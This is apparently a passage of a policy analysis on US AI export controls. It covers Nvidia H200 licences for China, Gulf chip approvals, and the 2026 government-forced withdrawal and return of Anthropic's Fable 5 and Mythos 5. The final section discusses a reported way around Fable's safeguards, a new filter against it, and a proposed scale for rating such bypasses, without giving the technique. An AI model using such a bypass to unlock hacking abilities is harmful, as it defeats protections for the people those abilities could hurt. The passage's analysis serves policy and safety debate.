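The last two conditions work together. Most of these chips are made in Taiwan, and Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) notes that BIS still presumes denial for shipments to China from countries other than the United States. The chips therefore have to pass through the United States, where the government can tax them as imports. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which probably explains this route.

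The 25% tariff raises money but does nothing to prevent misuse. It also gives the government a small financial incentive to approve sales. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter that ended in October 2026, so the tariff would have raised about $600 million if it had applied to all of those sales.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, argued that controlled sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem." The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler pressed staff to approve sales faster.

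The buyers also had a chance to influence the license conditions. When Commerce shared a proposed version with Nvidia in early 2026, Nvidia asked Alibaba and ByteDance for comments and passed their position on to the government. This account comes from a congressional summary of testimony by Nvidia's top lawyer, described in Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026). Commerce replied that agencies have long discussed proposed conditions with license applicants. It is unclear whether the government adopted any of the buyers' edits.

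At least one restriction seems to have failed. Khaleej Times cites a Reuters report that a Chinese university with close military ties bought H200s in October despite being on a US export blacklist.

### Approved, shipped and admitted

On November 19, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* disclosed that companies had sought to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. For comparison, the AI Diffusion Rule would have given an ordinary middle-tier country licenses for about 50,000 H100s over three years.

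BIS refused about three-quarters of the chips requested, at least for now. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reports that Tencent, Baidu and BYD got everything they asked for, while Alibaba got 75,000 of roughly 950,000. Tencent was already on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies when BIS approved its 150,000 chips. Company size and presence on that list do not explain the decisions very well, and the disclosed figures do not include the reasons.

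None of the approved chips had shipped by May, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. In July Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

Beijing was also restricting imports of Nvidia's H200 chips. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that it began admitting limited numbers case by case in August and required ByteDance and Tencent to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland. Several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 chips each by the autumn. Financial Express also reports that about 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter. Nvidia cannot have booked sales of most of those in the October quarter,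 because $2.4 billion for 600,000 chips would be only $4,000 each, far below the price of an H200.

If the United States had refused the licenses, it would have prevented fewer deliveries than one would expect from the number of licenses. China's government and its technology companies also wanted different things, so Alibaba's lobbying is weak evidence of what the government wanted.

### The position in December 2026

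Nvidia announced on November 17 that it had stopped shipping the H200 and related licensed chips to China. It did not explain why or rule out resuming. The BIS policy from January still allows officials to approve such sales, so the decision to stop was Nvidia's, even though it had pushed for permission to sell them.

Nvidia had also asked to sell Blackwell chips to China, but the administration never agreed, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Approving H200 sales did not force Washington to approve the next generation. However, Trump said in November that he might allow Blackwell sales in two or three years, once newer processors had replaced those chips (EconoTimes' *Trump Says Nvidia Could Sell Blackwell Chips to China* (2026)). That condition has the same weakness as a fixed release schedule, because Nvidia brings out a new generation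 every year or two and so is almost certain to meet it.

Congress may limit Trump's discretion over chip sales to China. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that by December 4, leaders of both chambers and the relevant committees had agreed to add three bills to the annual defense package. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to be trackable, and the Match Act would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. Both chambers still have to pass the package.

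Lau and colleagues had described an updated AI Overwatch Act as a permanent ban. If the 18-month version became law in December 2026, however, its minimum term would end around June 2028, a few months before the earliest date Trump mentioned.

### Tightenings and other explanations

| Date | Decision affecting advanced chips | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | A800 and H800 restricted | Tighter |
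| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule published | Tighter |
| April 2025 | License required for the H20 | Tighter |
| May 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule dropped | Looser |
| July 2025 | H20 sales allowed again | Looser |
| January 2026 | H200 moved to case-by-case review | Looser |
| Spring 2026 | Guidance on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries | Tighter |
| November 2026 | Licenses required for large-scale renting to Chinese companies | Tighter |

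After the first limits, the government tightened the rules five times and loosened them three times, so policy has not moved in only one direction. This count is crude because it weighs every change equally, and the H200 decision mattered more than the spring guidance. *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes that guidance as an attempt to close a gap. Several of the tightenings came only after Chinese companies had used a gap for a year or more.

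The change of president explains only part of the pattern. Joe Biden's administration only tightened controls, and all three loosenings came under Trump. But Trump's administration also imposed the license requirement for H20 chips and the November rule.

Lobbying explains more of the timing. The Gain AI Act would have given American buyers first claim on AI chips, but Nvidia, with White House support, had it removed from the 2025 defense bill. A year later, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told senators that the highest-end chips should go to American companies, and Senator Jim Banks asked why Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting the bill.

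By then, Nvidia had lost much of its influence in Congress. Huang had resigned in November over a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore customer under investigation for chip smuggling. He returned 11 days later, after Trump pressed Nvidia's board. At Huang's Senate Banking Committee hearing, Senator Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, said that if advanced chips were going to China, the door "must be slammed shut" (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The scandal made refusal easier, though it had little to do with how many licensed chips China had bought.

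It is harder to judge whether banning all sales would push China to expand its own chip industry. Huang told lawmakers in December that it would, according to Head Topics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang urges Congress to allow some chip sales* (2026). A former congressman makes the same case in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), citing Congress's 1998 decision to put satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by marketing satellites without American parts.

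Townhall also cites Huawei's shipments of 572,000 AI chips in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. This growth came while Washington was opening up H200 sales and Beijing was discouraging purchases. It could reflect earlier American refusals, Chinese policy or both. Shipment counts also don't measure how fast each chip is.

### Chips for the Emirates and Saudi Arabia

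The United States largely kept advanced chips out of the Gulf before 2025 because it feared they would reach China. These restrictions gave it leverage before it had supplied many chips. G42, the UAE's leading AI company, sold its Chinese investments and began removing Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in 2024.

Trump visited the Gulf in May 2025 and announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Press reports described a preliminary deal for up to 500,000 advanced chips a year. The first large approvals came that November and allowed up to 35,000 chips each for the UAE and Saudi Arabia, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026). The Commerce Department attached security and reporting requirements but described them only in general terms.

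These chip numbers are small compared with the planned data centers, so both countries would need more chips to fill them. The Abu Dhabi campus will include Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster involving G42, OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, wants more than six gigawatts of data centers by 2034 (The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (2026)). If each chip uses about two kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, 35,000 chips would draw about 70 megawatts, which is 7% of Stargate UAE's capacity and little more than 1% of Humain's target.

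In July 2026, BIS gave the UAE much more access to advanced chips. It let G42, G42's cloud company Core42, and American companies operating in the UAE, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon, buy them without a license. Other buyers in the UAE still need one. The published reasons included the UAE's help during the US-Israeli strikes on Iran, its trade with the United States and more than $1 trillion in investment (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). These reasons for rewarding an ally don't show that G42 had kept its chips secure.

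G42 and Core42 will lose this status on April 6, 2027, unless they become US companies or BIS renews its approval. The rule does not define "US company." Export-control experts interviewed for EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) said they had never seen such a condition and did not know how G42 could meet it. It might mean registering in an American state or selling a majority stake. June Park, a political economist quoted in EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026), expects Abu Dhabi to keep G42's present status rather than restructure the company.

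Looser requirements therefore replaced the original ones before the campus was complete, although the new access has an expiry date. In November, the UAE joined eight other American partners in pledging to protect sensitive AI technology. Outsiders cannot easily check whether the Gulf buyers have kept their promises or how many approved chips have arrived, because the public figures are mostly upper limits and plans.

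In a rough comparison of three Gulf countries, the war with Iran and American ownership of data centers seem to have influenced the 2026 chip approvals more than earlier approvals did. The UAE and Saudi Arabia were approved for chips up to the same limit in 2025, but only the UAE's main companies were allowed to buy them without a license in 2026. Qatar had no comparable approval in 2025, yet in November 2026 it got permission for 300,000 chips, 200,000 of which will go to American-owned data centers there.

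### Evidence for each mechanism

The history of chip sales gives some support to the idea that a recipient with partial access has less left to build itself. DeepSeek used H800s to train a model after it had become illegal to sell them to China. But China did not learn to manufacture chips from the ones it bought, and Huawei might have grown faster without American competition.

Nvidia had sales to lose in China, and its lobbying probably changed decisions in 2025. But that interest can shrink after a withdrawal. China provided only about 2.2% of Nvidia's data-center revenue in the October 2026 quarter, and giving that up cost the company much less than losing the H20 had. The Gulf projects are likely to create stronger pressure, because American companies are helping to build data centers that are worth little without more chips.

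The best example of precedent involves two suppliers. AMD received the same treatment as Nvidia for a chip with a higher total processing performance (TPP). Approvals for Qatar's neighbors may also have contributed to its own large approval. There is little sign that Beijing felt entitled to American chips, since it kept many of them out.

The administration reversed its H20 decision within three months, despite officials' reluctance to admit a mistake. The November 2026 tightening is more consistent with such reluctance. Eastland reports that BIS, which had approved the H200 sales, issued the rule at the direction of the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. The Nvidia scandal could also explain this.

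The evidence for dependence is also mixed. G42 accepted American demands to get chips, but China responded to talk of dependence by buying less. No comparable country was refused all chips throughout the period, so it is impossible to say whether China would have pressed less hard for the H200 if Nvidia had never sold it the A800.

The April 2027 deadline will be a better test than most of these decisions. If BIS renews G42's status even though the company has not changed, the condition will not have controlled access. If BIS lets the status lapse while Stargate UAE still needs chips, it will have refused a partner when, under this argument, refusing should be hardest.

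## The withdrawal and return of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, and switched them off for everyone three days later to comply with a US government order. Users had no warning that they would lose access. Dada calls this the first time a government has forced the withdrawal of a publicly released frontier model, in *How Europe must respond to America's AI warning shot*.

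The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. From then on, Anthropic needed a license before any foreign national, including its own foreign staff, could use either model, inside or outside the United States. According to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*, Anthropic could have faced criminal penalties for disobeying. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide within hours. Its other models stayed available.

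| Date in 2026 | Decision | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases both models | Anyone | Selected Glasswing partners |
| June 12 | Commerce requires a license for foreign nationals | No customers | No customers |
| June 26 | Commerce exempts a list of organizations | No customers | Listed US organizations, as Anthropic reconnected them |
| June 30 | Commerce lifts the controls | No customers until the next day | The same organizations |
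| July 1 | Anthropic restores Fable | Users of Anthropic's own services, then customers of other clouds | The same organizations, with other partners still waiting |

Fable was unavailable for about 19 days, roughly six times as long as it had been on sale.

### Two accounts of the danger

The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable's safeguards, which officials feared would give unapproved users access to its hacking abilities.

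Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, describes both sides' positions. David Sacks called the problem grave and said the administration reluctantly used export controls as a last resort after Anthropic refused its request to fix the problem or pull the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had seen only a narrow bypass exposing minor flaws, which other public models could also find. It argued that no developer can prevent every bypass, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new frontier releases.

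Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and rents it computing power, so it probably had little to gain from a false alarm. That makes its report credible, but it doesn't settle how much harm the bypass could have done.

The two sides also disagreed about what should count as a danger. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes between controlling a model because it adds to what attackers can already do and controlling it because it has any dangerous ability. Anthropic took the first, narrower view, much as DeepSeek applies lighter rules to a model weaker than the best open one. The argument for the broader view is that nobody can recall an ability once it has spread, though this applies less to a hosted model.

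Officials may also have worried that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Hoefer mentions a single-source report of this, but Anthropic says nobody raised it with the company.

### What Anthropic agreed to

US officials told Anthropic that they would lift the restrictions once it had addressed their concerns, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). The officials did not publish a test for deciding when it had done so.

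Mythos came back first, although it has fewer safeguards than Fable. That makes sense if the government was mainly worried about unknown users, because it could approve Mythos's users by name. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the approved list had over 100 US companies and federal agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time," according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

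Anthropic trained a new filter for Fable. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the filter blocks the technique found by Amazon in more than 99% of attempts, but also interrupts harmless programming requests more often. The Commerce Department's testing center tried the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong." If the old safeguards were already that strong, the new filter cannot be the only reason officials changed their minds.

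The rest of the bargain concerned Anthropic's future conduct. The Indian Express (2026) quotes a letter in which Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and address them, to report malicious activity, and to work with the government on standards and releases for Mythos, Fable and later models. Anthropic's own list is more specific:

- Officials get earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and can test the safeguards before broad release.
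- Anthropic tells the government promptly about significant bypasses and patterns of misuse.
- It provides staff and computing power for joint research.
- It works with the government and competitors on a voluntary security standard.

Some of this continued nearly two years of joint testing, so not all of it was a concession. But the government kept some control over access after the license requirement ended. On June 30, Anthropic was still coordinating with officials to restore Mythos to other Glasswing partners in the United States and abroad.

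Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of a bypass. A bypass would score higher if it added more to what existing tools can do, worked for more kinds of attack, took less effort to use, or was easier for others to find. A shared scale would give officials a clearer basis for acting, but the proposal does not specify the score at which a government should step in. Amazon's finding, as Anthropic describes it, would score low on added ability, so someone without a stake in the result should check the scale.

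### Whether hosted access is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell one company that it needs a license for a particular kind of transaction. The department had sent such letters to stop chip sales to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes the breadth of this one as unprecedented, because it covered every foreign national in the world.

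Suppose a French engineer in Boston on a work visa asks Fable to fix a program. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The difficulty is identifying what Anthropic has released. Rozenshtein considers three possibilities:

- **The weights** are the clearest example of technology, but they never leave Anthropic's servers and the engineer never sees them. A control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, perhaps including researchers needed to repair the safeguards.
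- **The answers** might qualify if they contain information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. Most answers contain nothing of the kind, and Lutnick's letter named the models rather than particular answers.
- **Access to the running model** is what the letter restricted, and it is the hardest to fit into the existing rules.

Commerce had itself said that remote use was not an export. Lawyers at Mayer Brown, writing for Mondaq, cite opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 in which BIS took this view of cloud software, provided that the supplier transferred no technology or source code. Companies have relied on those opinions, which are still on BIS's website. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology.

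Commerce could answer that distillation makes access equivalent to release, and Anthropic's own warnings about distillation would support that argument. The Harvard essay compares this to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes, with great effort, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the deemed-export rule excludes that version. The comparison is a good answer on the wording of the rule, but Commerce has a stronger case on policy, given how much distillation Anthropic has reported.

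The department cited two legal provisions for its order. One is a regulation on items that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for this concern, but they know of no precedent for extending the requirement to people from every country. The other provision, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), four members of Congress asked whether Commerce had followed the consultation and public notice process that the same section requires.

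Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* gives the case for acting anyway: a cautious government stops the possible export first and argues about the technical merits later. This is persuasive for the first few days but gets weaker as the suspension continues, because officials then have time to examine the evidence and narrow the order.

The pending Remote Access Security Act would give Commerce clearer authority. The House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026, according to Wise's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*. The U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* covers a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network if the secretary of commerce determines that this use could pose a serious risk. Commerce would still have to show that a hosted model is an item under export law.

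WilmerHale, Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown's lawyers all take the bill as a sign that Commerce lacked this power, though legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power an agency already has. Still, given the bill and Commerce's own opinions, the stronger argument under current law is that hosted access is not an export. BIS avoided the issue in its November rule on rented compute by requiring licenses for the chips.

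A court might have decided the matter after Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued the government on June 23. The company claimed a contractual right to use Fable and argued that Commerce had exceeded its legal powers, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The company also argued that Fable and its answers were "informational materials," which American sanctions law protects.

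Legion dropped the lawsuit after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. It therefore ended without a ruling on whether hosted access is an export, and Commerce could send a similar letter to another developer. A short suspension is hard to challenge because it may end before a judge reaches the main issue.

### Disruption and pressure to restore access

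Anthropic objected that the government had recalled a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Most of them could switch to Claude Opus 4.8, and nobody had used Fable for more than three days. Legion nevertheless described Fable as integral to its platform. Legion had reason to stress the damage to its business because it was suing over it, but a company whose software automatically adopts the newest model can also come to rely on that model quickly.

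Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to find every internal tool that might send requests to either model and check which foreign employees could use it. Even a business that had never chosen Fable directly could have to do this, because a supplier's product might use the model. Axios reports that losing the models weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies, whose organizations were not on the June 26 list.

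Pressure to restore access grew quickly. Within two days, more than 120 cybersecurity and other technology professionals had signed a letter asking the government to lift the controls, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. The House members wrote after six days and Legion sued after 11. This supports the idea that existing users resist losing access. But the signers also wanted a better process for assessing AI risk, which people who had never used Fable could want too.

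### Foreign plans to depend less on American models

European leaders called for the continent to develop its own frontier models, according to Semafor's *US’ Mythos restrictions heighten EU tech fears*. *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026) reports that proposals in India included a $5 billion annual fund and greater use of open-source models. Supporters of both projects already wanted domestic AI before June, and the shutdown gave them a new argument for it.

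Researchers quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* disagree about what Europe should do. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wants Europe to develop and run its own capable models. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen points out that Europe lacks the large data centers and electricity supply to do so. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubts that Europe can compete with models like Fable. He would secure access to such models through contracts tied to data-center investment and back them with credible trade threats.

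Dada proposes doing both. Europe hosts 5% of the world's AI computing power and the United States more than 75%. The goal is to raise Europe's share to 20% within five years, partly by letting American companies build there in return for guaranteed access to frontier models. That would make the dependence more mutual, as it has become between the United States and South Korea in nuclear power. Europe would not get the weights, so Washington could still order a shutdown, but American companies would have more to lose from one.

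European businesses seem less eager than their politicians to change suppliers. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* finds that most still put performance ahead of independence. However, the cloud deals it cites, which Thales and Telefónica signed with Google, date from May, so they show only what the companies wanted before the shutdown.

These efforts can't be judged by their models yet, because building a competitive one from so far behind would take years. Budgets will be a better early sign of which governments take the risk of another cutoff seriously. Those that pay for data centers after Fable's return do, and those that only gave speeches in June probably don't.

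### Technical and political reversibility

Anthropic showed that a provider can withdraw a hosted model from the whole world in an evening and bring it back weeks later.

But the company could not immediately separate an American user from a Canadian one, so it could only shut out everyone and later readmit organizations on a list. A supplier has to know who its users are beforehand if it wants to cut off one group without hurting the rest.

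The political evidence is much harder to interpret, because the controls lasted only 18 days and there are several plausible reasons why:

- Anthropic may have fixed the problem. It did add a filter, although Axios could not establish how the company had satisfied officials when Mythos returned.
- The danger may have been small from the start, as Anthropic argued.
- Officials may have wanted only a few weeks. One told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government's own security was stronger, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.
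- The government may have lifted the controls because Anthropic had promised to cooperate on future releases.
- Users, Congress and allies may have made a longer suspension too costly. Rozenshtein also thought a prolonged ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry.

Only the last of these would mean that wide access is politically hard to take back. If officials had always planned to restore Fable within weeks, its return was what they intended. The timing does little to distinguish between the explanations. Mythos began to return three days after Legion sued, on the House members' deadline for answers, and by then Anthropic had also spent two weeks working on the safeguards.

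Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. The government, which earned nothing from its sales, then forced Anthropic to withdraw it. That fits the argument for giving such decisions to a body without a financial interest, though Anthropic may have resisted simply because it found the evidence weak. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to settle the dispute once the government had acted.

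The suspension also came before users depended heavily on Fable, because the model was new and they had a close substitute. Withdrawing a model that banks and hospitals had used for a year would disrupt far more people, and public pressure might make officials back down even if the danger remained.

The government's next request was easier to accept. Two weeks later, OpenAI agreed to release GPT-5.6 first to approved partners, which took no model away from existing users, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, disliked having the government pick customers. OpenAI had also just seen a competitor lose its two best models overnight, which made a delay of a few weeks seem minor, though it might have agreed without that example.
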